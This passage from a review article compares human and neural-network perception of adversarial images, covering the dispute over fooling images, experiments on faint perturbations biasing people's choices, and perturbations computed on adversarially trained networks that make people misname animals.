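These figures are much lower than 98%, 91% and 88%, but so is the baseline. At most about 2.5% of random guessers would pass the stricter test, compared with 45% or 50% for the original count. Dujmović and colleagues made a similar comparison in their first draft, writing that agreement "drops" from 88% to 58% when each participant has to pass a significance test. They deleted the paragraph after Firestone objected that the baseline had fallen from 45% to 5%, which if anything made the new figure more impressive.

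The stricter count is nearly useless for the static images. The post finds that only 8.4% of participants were significantly above chance, which it calls exceptionally troubling. But each participant had only eight trials, and the post's code uses a 99% confidence interval for this experiment, so passing required at least five matches. Only about one in a thousand random guessers would manage that.

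The post makes a better point about the design of that experiment, which kept all eight static images in view, so participants could rule out the ones they had already chosen. Scores rose from roughly 23% on the first trial to 35% on the last. Zhou and Firestone interpret this as practice, but it could be elimination. Elimination alone cannot raise the average score above chance, because pairing eight labels with eight images at random still gives one match on average, or 12.5%, but it can help someone who recognises two or three of the images to place the rest. The first trial could not have been affected by elimination, and its score was already well above chance.

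The results for the digits are worse. According to the post, people answered "8" far more often than any other digit, regardless of the machine's label. A fixed preference like this would not raise mean agreement above 11.1% if the machine's labels were spread evenly over the digits, so it probably does not account for the whole 16%. Even so, the participants had very little idea which labels LeNet had assigned. This experiment was also the closest to the original puzzle, in which the machine's label for a picture changes even though people still see the same thing.

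### Where the agreement came from

Agreement between people and AlexNet varied widely across the 48 fooling images. Dujmović and colleagues examined the images one at a time, using data from the 48-label experiments. A few looked like the thing named, such as the "chainlink fence". Others shared features with the category, such as the repeated rectangles of the "computer keyboard". On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. For at least three quarters of the images, the most popular human answer was not AlexNet's label, which ranked ninth or tenth on average.

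Zhou and Firestone had summarised the same responses more favourably, reporting that AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected from random answers. Both descriptions are accurate, because people tended towards the machine's label but did not consistently choose it.

Firestone complained in his review that the Bristol group called the images with above-chance agreement a "subset" when they were the majority, 27 of 48 in this experiment and 41 of 48 in the one with two labels. He also thought it unfair to dwell on the hardest task. Participants often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read 48 labels. The group replied that it had chosen this task because it came closest to what a network does and because its result was the most impressive in the study.

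A simple correction for guessing makes the experiments easier to compare. Suppose a participant knows the machine's label for a fraction q of the images and guesses at random on the others. If a is the mean agreement and c the chance level, then

q = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The value of q falls from 48% with one random alternative to 8% with all 48 labels, although the images are the same. If people either recognised the machine's category in an image or saw nothing in it, q would stay roughly constant regardless of the number of labels. Part of the drop may be due to people not reading every label. The rest suggests partial knowledge, in which people see enough to rule out a pinwheel but not enough to pick one label out of 48.

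Participants probably weren't thinking about the machine. Mean agreement was 10.1% when they tried to guess its answer and 10.0% when they said what they saw. This fits a remark by Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, that people tend to assume an AI system decides much as they do. If so, participants told to "think like a machine" would have chosen the label that looked best to them. The digits were an exception, because the rules excluded the answer that looked best.

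The corner patches produced the second-highest mean agreement, 73%, because people could recognise the target in some of them. The researchers who invented the attack had noticed that its patches sometimes resemble miniature versions of the target, and the blog post shows examples, including a tiny milk container in the "milk can" patch. It is interesting that the attack produces such pictures without being designed to, but they are clearly visible changes to the image.

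### Choosing the wrong answers

The Bristol group suspected that the random labels had made the task too easy, and tested this in the first of its own five experiments. Each experiment had 200 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The researchers took ten of the 48 fooling images and wrote two sets of answers for each, both of which included AlexNet's label. One set added three random labels, and the other added three labels for things that the researchers thought shared some visible feature with the image, such as "table lamp" for the orange "volcano" curve.

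Participants agreed with AlexNet on 49.8% of the images when choosing among random labels, but on only 28.5% when choosing among competing labels, a small but statistically significant difference from the 25% expected by chance (p = 0.003). After correction for guessing, the rates were 33% and 5%. AlexNet had chosen the same labels with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 categories, including the competing ones.

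Firestone considered this close to "double-dipping", because the researchers had used their own judgment to find the labels that best fitted each image, so it was no surprise that other people found those labels attractive too. Zhou and Firestone had claimed only that people would prefer the machine's label more often than if the images meant nothing to them, not that they would rank it first out of 1,000. In their reply, Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged the danger of choosing labels this way and said they did not conclude that agreement would be close to chance if people saw all 1,000 labels. They argued that the size of the drop in agreement showed that an image AlexNet assigns to one category suggests several categories to a person.

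Zhou and Firestone had themselves tried a harder alternative, the machine's second choice, and concluded from the result that people notice "deeper features" than colour. The Bristol group doubts this because AlexNet gave its first choice more than 99% of the probability, so its second choice had less than 1% and may not be the label people would find most tempting.

Random labels are often absurd, and the Bristol labels were chosen by people looking for strong competitors, so neither set of wrong answers is neutral. The machine's second-ranked labels fall between the two, and no one picked them by eye, so the 62% from the experiment that used them is perhaps the fairest single figure in the dispute. It corresponds to a q of 23%. A recalculation in the blog post, with slightly different exclusions, gave a mean of 60.6%.

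### Choosing the images

The next Bristol experiment used the same categories with different images. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five fooling images for each category, and Zhou and Firestone had used one of the five. If people and AlexNet recognized penguins in the same way, people should agree with AlexNet's label for any of the five penguin images. The Bristol group asked 100 people to pick the image in each set that looked most like its category and the one that looked least like it, then tested new participants on ten categories. Agreement was far above the 25% chance level for the best images but significantly below chance for the worst, although AlexNet's confidence was just as high for both. In the tile roof category, agreement was 75% for one image and about 17% for another.

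Zhou and Firestone had expected such a mixture, suggesting that an attack may always produce some images that people can decipher and some that they can't, and that only human testing would separate them. Firestone pointed out that he and Zhou had used the images Nguyen and colleagues displayed rather than hand-picking their own. That protects against bias by Zhou and Firestone, though researchers do not usually choose the pictures in their figures at random. The result does rule out one strong interpretation of the 2019 study, that people and AlexNet share whole categories, because they agree at most about particular pictures.

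A third experiment compared four kinds of fooling image, each with ten labels to choose from, so chance agreement was 10%. Agreement averaged 26% for images that fooled networks trained on ImageNet. For images that fooled networks trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, it was 13.5% when the images had regular patterns and 10.4% when they looked like static. The 13.5% result was statistically significant, and Firestone counted it as support for his position. Dujmović and colleagues replied that participants had favoured the digits "0" and "1" regardless of the image, and that the 13.5% falls to chance after correcting for this.

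*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, a conference paper by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), reports an earlier version of this experiment. Average agreement hid wide variation among the ten patterned ImageNet images, from 5% for one to 59% for another. Participants also rated their confidence, and their ratings were far lower than the networks' 99.6%. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because softmax can turn modest differences between a network's scores into near-certainty. Zhou and Firestone had noted that applying the same function to the votes of a group of people might also produce a "confident" answer.

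Participants most clearly failed to agree with the networks in the fourth experiment. The Bristol group made its own static images, starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or a second network, ResNet-18, was more than 99% confident of a chosen category. Participants saw three of these images with photographs of the category and picked the image that matched. They performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any individual image. Firestone accepted the result and called it the most interesting part of the paper, but suggested that the limits of human eyesight explain it.

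The contrast with Zhou and Firestone's static images, on which people scored 29% against a chance level of 12.5%, is at least partly due to how the two sets of images were made. Nguyen and colleagues evolved the images that Zhou and Firestone used, and a small object is visible near the middle of many of them. The gradient method left nothing that people could use. The term "fooling image" therefore covers pictures that differ greatly in how much a person can make out, and researchers can learn little about one kind by studying another.

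### Images that fool ten networks

The eLife reviewers pointed out that networks do not always agree with each other about adversarial images, which is a problem for every experiment of this kind. If two copies of AlexNet, trained on separate sets of photographs, agreed with each other only at chance level, then chance-level agreement between AlexNet and people would not show that people differ from networks. The Bristol group had not thought of this and ran a fifth experiment in response.

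From 10,000 evolved images, the researchers selected 20 that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. This time they asked 20 other people to suggest labels for each image and used the suggestions to guide their choice of competing answers, which partly answers the double-dipping objection. The pattern was the same as before. People's agreement with the networks was well above chance with random alternatives. With competing alternatives it was slightly but significantly below chance, although the networks agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. People agreed with each other more than they agreed with the networks.

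Two features of the design weaken the conclusion. First, all ten networks were trained on ImageNet, so their agreement may reflect the shared training photographs. Nobody tested networks trained on separate collections, a case the reviewers raised. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that different visual experience could explain part of the gap between networks and people. Second, before the experiment, the first author removed any images that he considered real examples of their category. The group had also excluded such images, including the chainlink fence, from its first experiment. Removing the images that people find easy to recognise is bound to lower agreement between people and networks.

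The exclusions reflect a disagreement about which images count as adversarial. The Bristol group and the blogger hold that a picture that looks like a chainlink fence isn't adversarial, and that a network that labels it "chainlink fence" is correct. Zhou and Firestone count it because researchers published it in a set of images meant to show how much machine vision differs from human vision. Counting every image from a published set makes some of the agreement between people and networks trivial, but counting only images that people cannot recognise means no experiment could find that people recognise them. The most defensible course is to test a random sample of everything an algorithm produces, which neither group did.

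### Shared features or educated guesses

Both groups accept that agreement was above chance in all eight of the original experiments. They differ about what people were responding to.

Zhou and Firestone think that adversarial images "truly do share core visual features" with the objects whose labels networks assign to them. For example, an image that a network labels a bagel is more like a bagel than like a roof. The image resembles a bagel without appearing to be one, but the network can only output the best label available, which doesn't capture that difference. They suspect that these shared features also help explain why fooling images transfer from one network to another. They add that nobody had designed the images with human vision in mind, which should have made agreement between people and networks harder to find.

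Dujmović and colleagues argue that the participants were making educated guesses by noticing a colour or a curve, eliminating the labels that didn't fit, and choosing among the rest. People and the network may well use some of the same cues, but these leave a person with a handful of candidates, while the network chooses one category with near-certainty. The network must therefore be relying on something else, which people either cannot see or do not use. The group connects this with non-robust features, which are image patterns that predict a category in the training data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

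Their exchange about one label shows how close the two readings are. One image in the third Bristol experiment had the label "lesser panda", but few participants chose that label. Firestone objected that many people do not know the name, and predicted that they would have chosen "red panda", the animal's other name, because the image has a red patch in the middle. The Bristol group replied that this would prove its point, since choosing "red panda" because of a red patch is what it means by an educated guess.

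In his review, Firestone said that he and Zhou had held this view all along. Their paper describes both networks and participants as picking whichever label fits best. But it also presents the bagel-and-pretzel experiment as evidence that people go beyond superficial resemblance, so the Bristol group's criticism was fair. The group was less fair in suggesting that the modest conclusion was not worth drawing. The review quotes a message in which Nguyen told Firestone that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues answered that Nguyen's team had claimed only that such images are *possible*, which remains true, and that the team had already noticed that some of its images become recognisable once a viewer knows the label.

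The guessing account fits the data better, because agreement falls sharply when the alternative labels are more plausible. This does not establish the Bristol group's conclusion that networks and people categorise objects in "fundamentally different ways". A person who narrows an abstract pattern down to four plausible objects, including the network's answer, has still extracted some of the same information as the network.

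### Later work and the "knowable noise" conjecture

Firestone later defended the use of forced choice for comparing people with machines. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) argue that asking people to describe what they perceive can underestimate what they know. They used distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition program recognised but that no listener in an earlier study could write down. When listeners were given a more specific task, such as distinguishing the commands from similar non-speech sounds or supplying the last word of a familiar phrase, they often succeeded. This is a good argument for using forced choice to detect a weak ability, but it does not answer the Bristol group's complaint about the choice of alternatives and the strength of the effect. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* covers the more general problem of when a difference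 in behaviour reflects a difference in underlying ability.

Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) avoided the argument over artificial patterns by using ordinary photographs that many networks get wrong. Networks label a photograph of a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, for example, and one of a straw beach umbrella as a broom. They report in *When will AI misclassify?* that people could predict which photographs would cause errors and what the errors would be, first when choosing between two options and then when photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream. Because the photographs were unaltered, the results don't show whether people are sensitive to perturbations, but they do suggest that many of a network's everyday mistakes follow resemblances that people can see.

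Zhou and Firestone had proposed a broader "knowable noise" conjecture. It holds that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target category if it meets three conditions: its noise is visible to a physical sensor such as the eye, its images are robust and transfer to other systems, and the system under attack recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

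The fifth Bristol experiment comes closest to testing the conjecture, because its images were visible and fooled nearly all of ten networks. Whether its result supports the conjecture depends on what "resemble" means. People thought the images looked more like the network's category than like a random one, as the conjecture predicts, but not more than they looked like other categories with similar shapes and colours. Zhou and Firestone did not say which comparison they meant. Unless the comparison is specified, the conjecture is easy to satisfy, since almost any coloured shape resembles some categories more than others.

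The conjecture also excludes perturbations too faint to notice, the kind that made the subject famous. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda almost imperceptibly, and a network then labelled it a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone would see a gibbon in that picture, even in a forced choice.

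## Faint perturbations with unlimited viewing time

In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether faint perturbations could influence people's choices when nothing else in the picture favored one answer over another. The changes were as small as 2 levels out of 255, and people could look for as long as they liked.

One account describes a perturbed photograph as containing two signals, a predominant one from the object in front of the camera and a subordinate one from the perturbation. Networks label the photograph according to the subordinate signal, while people answer according to the predominant one. The 2018 experiment weakened the predominant signal by making the object hard to see. The 2023 experiments left the object clearly visible but made it useless for answering the question.

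### Two versions of one photograph

In each trial, participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and answered a question such as which looked more cat-like. For a photograph of a vase of flowers, the researchers might perturb one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They measured the bias as the percentage of choices that matched the networks' predictions, minus 50.

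Showing a pair can also strengthen a faint signal. If each copy's pixel values can differ from the original's by at most 2 levels, the two copies can differ from each other by up to 4.

The participants worked online from North America, on computers rather than phones. Each completed 104 trials at their own pace. Eight of these were checks with an obvious answer, such as unaltered images of a cat and a dog side by side. The session ended if a participant failed one check, or two in Experiment 4. The researchers told participants to use their own perceptual judgment and said their answers would be compared with a machine's.

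The team computed the perturbations on six ImageNet networks together, with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, under L∞ limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. As in 2018, it merged ImageNet's fine categories into familiar ones. If Sᵢ is the networks' average score for fine category i, the score for a broad category c is

S_c = log Σ_{i in c} exp(Sᵢ) − log Σ_{j not in c} exp(Sⱼ)

This is the logarithm of the odds that the picture belongs to c. ImageNet has 120 kinds of dog but only 7 kinds of bottle, which could have made one target easier to reach than the other. When an experiment paired two such targets, the researchers evened the numbers by using a random subset of the larger group.

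People at home view their screens from different distances and angles. To allow for this, the search randomly rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, rescaled it and shifted it at every step, to find a perturbation that worked on average across these versions. Such a perturbation cannot depend on the exact position of each pixel. The results therefore apply to faint perturbations made to fool several networks and to work despite changes in viewing distance and angle. An ordinary attack on a single network might have less effect on people.

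### What each experiment compared

The three main experiments differed in the pair they showed. Each design left open an alternative explanation that another one addressed.

| Experiment | People | Pair shown | Average bias (95% interval) | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like and the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 points | The question confused people | One copy is simply sharper |
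| 3 | 396 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | The two perturbations differ in strength or texture | One copy looks more distorted |
| 4 | 389 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat" in one copy and "truck" in the other | 5 to 7 points | People prefer one copy whatever the question | People interpret an odd question in different ways |

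The question in Experiment 2 was the most natural one, because a person can sensibly judge which of two cats is more cat-like. But a perturbation might raise the networks' "cat" score just by sharpening the picture, or lower the score by blurring it. People would then choose the clearer photograph, and their choices would be weak evidence that the perturbations changed how cat-like the images looked.

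The upright and flipped perturbations in Experiment 3 match in size and texture, but they may still not be equally visible when added to a photograph. In a separate control experiment, the upright versions looked more distorted, but further analysis indicated that people had not based their choices in Experiment 3 on distortion.

Experiment 4 gives the strongest evidence, because participants answered two questions about the same pairs. In some blocks of trials they chose the more cat-like copy and in others the more truck-like one. Suppose that people have a general liking b for the first copy, perhaps because it looks sharper, and a real sensitivity s to the targets. The rates at which they choose the predicted copy are then

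Asked for "cat": 0.5 + s + b

Asked for "truck": 0.5 + s − b

The average is 0.5 + s, so the general preference for one picture cancels out. Sharpness, distortion and a habit of choosing the left-hand picture cannot produce a bias in this design, because none of them changes with the question. But the design required an odd task, in which participants had to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Some may have judged by colour and others by shape, which would probably weaken the bias rather than create one.

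Experiment 4 leaves two gaps. First, unlike Experiment 3, it does not rule out the possibility, left open by the false condition in 2018, that a perturbation carries a suggestive texture that works anywhere on the picture. Second, every category pair set an animal against a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock), so people could have answered from something as general as rounded versus straight-edged patterns. The result shows that people used information in the perturbations, but not that the information was specific to cats.

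### A bias of a few percentage points

People leaned towards the networks' choice in all three experiments. The bias was reliable for all four category conditions in each experiment, although it was stronger for some categories than others. The bias also grew with the size of the perturbation.

At the smallest perturbation size, 2 levels, the bias remained statistically reliable in all three experiments after correction for multiple tests. It was 2 percentage points in Experiment 4. The average over all four sizes was 5 to 7 points, so the three larger sizes must have averaged roughly 6 to 9.

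Elsayed and Mozer, who both worked on the study, said that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. This is consistent with the result, because people often use perceptual signals too weak for them to notice. The feeling also suggests that participants were not making the kind of educated guesses that Dujmović and colleagues described. Such guessing may have contributed at 16 levels, but it is less likely when the two pictures look nearly identical.

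The experiment can't show whether everyone is slightly sensitive or a few people are much more so. If the 96 real trials were divided evenly among the four sizes, each person gave 24 answers at the 2-level size, and chance alone would spread individual scores by about 10 percentage points around the true rate. The reported effect size implies an observed spread of about 11 points, so the scores give little evidence of differences between people.

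A demonstration can make the effect look bigger than it is. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein showed his audience one pair of pictures at 2 levels and asked for a show of hands. He saw about 50% more hands for the picture perturbed towards "cat", which would be a split of 60 to 40. But this was only one pair, and audience members could see how others were voting. He put the bias in the experiment at 2 to 3%.

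### Agreement on individual pictures, and the checks

If people and networks respond to the same patterns, the pairs on which a network has the strongest preference should also sway people most. The researchers compared people's bias on 1,536 pairs in each experiment with the preference of a network that was not used to make the perturbations. The rank correlations were 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4, all highly significant.

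These correlations are weak, but the human scores were noisy. The sample sizes work out at about 24 answers per pair, so even a network that matched people's underlying leanings perfectly would not have produced a correlation close to 1. However, differences in perturbation size may have inflated the correlations a little, because the 1,536 pairs seem to include all four sizes, and larger perturbations affect both people and networks more.

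Veerabadran and colleagues also looked for duller explanations:

- **A few unusual pictures.** For almost all the conditions in Experiment 4, the biases of individual pairs were consistent with a normal distribution, with no sign that a handful of outliers produced the average.
- **Visible marks.** People were not measurably more sensitive to the perturbations that stood out most on MS-SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look.
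- **A changed object.** When people simply had to classify single pictures perturbed by 16 levels, they made relatively few errors. The perturbations had not turned the object into something else.
- **An artefact of the analysis.** The effects disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data.

The first of these checks is weaker than it sounds, because random variation in 24 answers per pair would look roughly normal anyway. The check could reveal a few pictures with very large biases, but not a mix of pictures that had a slight effect and pictures that had none.

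No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the paired-image experiments by late 2026. The original team's results are consistent across separate groups of several hundred people, and its data are public. The *Author Correction* (2024) to the paper changed only image credits and references. But one laboratory designed all of the experiments, so a replication elsewhere, with new photographs and categories, would add considerably to the evidence.

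Evidence from human brain scans is limited. Han and colleagues reported in 2019 that early visual cortex represents adversarial perturbations differently from ordinary random noise, as it must if the perturbations are to influence choices at all. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which tested networks fitted to brain scans, still described the effect of targeted noise on brain responses as unknown. It therefore mostly used perturbations that people in a pilot experiment could not detect. Experiments 2 to 4 suggest this may not be a complete safeguard, since a difference people barely notice can still shift their choices.

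### Comparing 52% with 85.3%

In the paper's Experiment 4, at 2 levels, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. The figure was 85.3% for a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations.

The correction for guessing that made the fooling-image experiments comparable works here too. With a chance level of 50%, a rate of p means that a fraction

f = 2p − 1

of choices follows the perturbation, if the rest are random. This gives 4% for people and about 71% for the network, a ratio of nearly 18 to 1. The human figure is uncertain. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 53%, which puts f between about 2% and 6%.

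The fraction f does not necessarily describe what happens on individual trials. The network gives the same answer every time it sees a pair, so its 85.3% is a share of pairs, and it chose the other picture in the remaining 14.7%. People may have been weakly influenced by the perturbation on every trial, rather than following it on 4% of trials and ignoring it on the rest. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychophysics, assumes that every picture produces a noisy impression and that the person picks the picture with the stronger one. The rate is then p = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d′ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. On this model d′ is about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network, a ratio of around 20 to 1. The two models make different assumptions about single trials but give a gap of about the same size.

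Inattention cannot explain much of the gap between people and the network. If participants answered at random on a fifth of trials, the 4% would rise only to 5% on the rest. For the figure on attentive trials to match the network's, participants would have had to be inattentive on about 94% of trials, and they would then have failed the checks. Veerabadran and colleagues call inattention a minor factor and attribute most of the gap to differences in training, goals and wiring.

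### Convolutional and self-attention networks

If perturbations made for networks influence people because the networks resemble the brain, the most brain-like networks should produce the most effective perturbations. The team tested this with two kinds of network, both published by 2021.

A convolutional network passes small filters across the picture, so its early layers respond to small areas. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The visual cortex works in a broadly similar way and partly inspired the design. A self-attention network, also called a vision transformer, divides the picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Engineers originally developed this method for language, not to imitate the visual system.

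The researchers used two convolutional networks and two self-attention networks, all trained on the same pictures. The two kinds were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%, so neither training data nor general ability would favour one of them. In a version of Experiment 4 with 381 people, participants chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from the convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from the self-attention networks. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not reliable (p = 0.062).

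That does not show that the two are equal. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0 to 2 percentage points. The biases were only 1.5 and 2.5 points, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with self-attention perturbations being twice as effective. Both biases were smaller than the 5 to 7 points in the original Experiment 4, perhaps because each attack had to fool only two networks instead of six.

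### Experiment 5: a direct choice between the two

Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of perturbation directly. The researchers made two copies of a photograph and perturbed both towards the same class, such as "cat", by up to 16 levels, using a different kind of network for each copy. They then asked 396 people which copy looked more cat-like. People preferred the self-attention copy, with a 95% interval of 10 to 13 percentage points. The two sets of pictures did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast.

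The self-attention perturbations seemed to follow the edges in the original photographs more closely. To measure this, the team smoothed each perturbation with a filter that preserves strong edges, ran a standard edge detector and counted the edge elements it found. Perturbations from self-attention networks had significantly more. People also tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so the edge count explains very little of their choices.

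A direct comparison is more sensitive than two separate ones, which may explain why Experiment 5 found such a clear preference when the earlier test did not. However, Experiment 5 lacks the control that made Experiment 4 convincing. Both copies had the same target, and nobody asked participants which looked more like something else. If people see crisp, edge-like changes as more object-like in general, they would choose the self-attention copy whether the question was about cats, bottles or tractors. Asking about an unrelated category would have shown how much of the preference depended on the target.

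### Shape bias as an explanation

The researchers suspected that people preferred the self-attention copies because self-attention networks, like people, give more weight to shape. They measured this with a kind of test that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, in which a picture combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. In the usual version, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes it, there are 1,280 such pictures, made from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. The score is

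shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of pictures that a network labels by shape and n_t the number that it labels by texture. Veerabadran and colleagues obtained 46.9% for the self-attention model and 41.7% for the convolutional one. Both therefore followed texture more often than shape, and they differed by about 5 points.

Later work gives reasons to be wary of such scores. The "texture" in these pictures often includes colour and pieces of outline, according to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), and it tends to cover more of the picture than the shape does, which makes networks more likely to give texture answers. People in the original test answered by choosing among icons, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the test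 shows which cue determines the answer when the two conflict, but not how much a network depends on either in ordinary pictures.

The shape-bias comparison also involves two models with different architectures, which differ in many other ways. For example, the self-attention model was less sensitive to several kinds of image noise. The researchers think its greater use of shape caused this, but they did not vary shape bias on its own, so it remains a reasonable guess that shape bias influenced people's preference.

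### Image statistics or brain-like wiring

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that perturbations influence both people and networks because both are sensitive to "subtle, higher-order statistics of natural images", not because the networks have a brain-like structure. Higher-order statistics involve many pixels at once, such as how short edges line up to form a contour, while low-order statistics include average brightness, contrast and how similar neighbouring pixels are.

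There is good evidence that a network doesn't need brain-like wiring to find patterns that influence people. Self-attention networks have little in common with the layout of the visual cortex, yet their perturbations influenced people at least as much as those from convolutional networks. Experiment 5 suggests, however, that wiring does affect how well a network finds these patterns.

The positive half of the claim, that the networks learned regularities in the images themselves, is harder to establish. The mirrored control in Experiment 3 shows that low-order properties of the perturbation are not enough to explain the effect, because the mirrored perturbation has the same ones. But the networks all learned from labels that reflect human categories, as well as from natural images. A network trained to reproduce people's use of the word "cat" might learn what people find cat-like, which is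 not quite the same as learning a regularity in the images. Separating the two would require networks trained on the same images without labels, or with different ones, which the study did not include.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence for shared image structure. The researchers averaged the perturbations that 270 networks produced for the same photograph. Averaging largely cancelled the noise peculiar to each network and revealed an outline of the object, often with light and dark reversed. The researchers then amplified these averages and showed them to people without the photographs. People chose the right object from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

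The shared pattern also reduced the networks' accuracy the most. At an L∞ size of about 5 levels, the averaged perturbations cut the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network cut it only to 63.3%. The part of the perturbation over the object lowered accuracy far more than the part over the background. This helps to explain why attacks on several networks at once might also work on people, who would respond only to what the networks have in common. But the perturbations in the recognition test were untargeted, and people were recognising the original object, which the perturbation was partly cancelling. The test is therefore close to the "less cat-like" copies in Experiment 2, and it does not show that a faint perturbation towards "sheep" contains a recognisable sheep.

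Other evidence complicates the claim that self-attention networks are closer to people. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) attacked 283 networks and measured how well the changes matched the parts of a picture that people had marked as important for recognition, such as an animal's face. Attacks on convolutional networks matched these parts significantly better than attacks on vision transformers did. The match also worsened as networks became more accurate. The correlation was −0.15 for the most accurate network and 0.38 for one that was about 11 percentage points less accurate.

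The two studies measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. Linsley and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's label, which can happen by damaging the original object. In Experiments 4 and 5, a perturbation had to suggest a new object, and it could do so in an empty patch of sky that nobody would mark as important. Linsley and colleagues also did not ask people to judge the perturbed pictures. They found that when networks were trained to use the same parts of a picture as people, attacks on those networks matched those parts much better. If those attacks also biased people more in a test like Experiment 4, that would be better evidence about what people and networks share than a comparison of two architectures, because researchers could change which parts of a picture a network uses without changing its architecture.

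## Perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks

Perturbations computed on standard networks shifted people's choices by at most a few percentage points when viewing time was unlimited. Gaziv and colleagues got much larger effects by computing perturbations on adversarially trained networks. Their perturbations made people call a dog a crab, a fish or a bird, and the team could usually choose which category people reported.

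The idea came from the fact that robust networks still make errors under attack, but only with larger perturbations. Guo, Lee and colleagues had also reported that neurons in the monkey visual system are about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as robust networks are (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, 2022). If human vision resembles a robust network, people should make similar errors, and a robust network should help researchers find the pictures that cause them.

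### Four networks and nine animals

The team used four versions of ResNet50, a convolutional network, that differed only in their training. One was a standard network. The other three were trained on images with perturbations up to an L2 size of 1, 3 or 10, for pixel values between 0 and 1, and these limits serve as their robustness levels. Nine familiar answer choices came from an existing grouping of ImageNet categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

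For each photograph, the researchers computed one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one towards each of the other animals. They repeated this for each network at a range of L2 sizes, mostly up to 30.

The 119 participants worked online and had first passed a simple recognition test. In each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then a ring of nine labelled buttons in random order. Participants had unlimited time to answer. They received feedback only on unaltered pictures, so they could not learn to see past the perturbations.

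The team's correction for inattention is a short formula. If a person answers at random on a share γ of trials, and p′ is the observed share of some answer, the corrected share is

p = (p′ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The correction made little difference. The supplement to the NeurIPS conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives a median lapse rate of zero and a mean of 4.9%.

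### From a lost animal to a chosen one

When photographs had untargeted perturbations of size 30 from the level-3 network, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. By comparison, people misnamed 11.6% of unaltered photographs and 13.4% of photographs with random noise of the same size. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect at any size up to 30.

The 90% figure for the untargeted perturbations shows that the original animal had become unrecognisable, but not that people saw a different animal. Someone who could make out nothing and pressed one of the nine buttons at random would miss the original category 89% of the time.

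When targeted perturbations of size 30 came from a robust network of level 3 or 10, people chose the target animal about 60% of the time. Chance is 11%, but the rate expected without a perturbation is lower, because a person who can still see a dog will rarely answer "crab". People misidentified 11.6% of unaltered photographs, or about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong animals. Poor image quality can't explain the 60%, because the researchers pushed each photograph towards eight different animals and people's answers followed the target.

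As a simpler baseline, the team blended each photograph with a random photograph of the target animal, limiting the change to the same L2 size. Blending had no clear effect on people's answers, while perturbations of the same size made with the robust network were far more effective. An L2 change of 30 covers only 23% of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, so blending a dog with a cat leaves only a faint image of the cat over the dog.

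Training a network to be more robust did not always make its perturbations more effective on people. The researchers measured the smallest perturbation that made people choose the target more than 10% of the time, and report 9 for the level-3 network and 11 for the level-10 network. Blending came third at 47 and the level-1 network fourth at 196, but both values lie outside the range of 0 to 30 that the researchers say they searched, so only the ranking is usable. The standard network never reached the 10% threshold. Perturbations from networks trained against L∞ perturbations also affected people much less than those from networks trained against L2 perturbations.

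People were still harder to affect than the surrogate, a second level-3 ResNet50. A perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as the surrogate's. Part of this gap may arise because the surrogate has the same design and training method as the network under attack. A robust network with a different architecture would have made a more neutral comparison, but the study tested only ResNet50.

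### Other starting pictures and other targets

The effect did not depend on the photographs coming from ImageNet:

| Starting picture | Answers matching the target, level-3 network, size 30 |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs of the nine animals | 60% |
| Photographs of the same animals from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs, including snapshots | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

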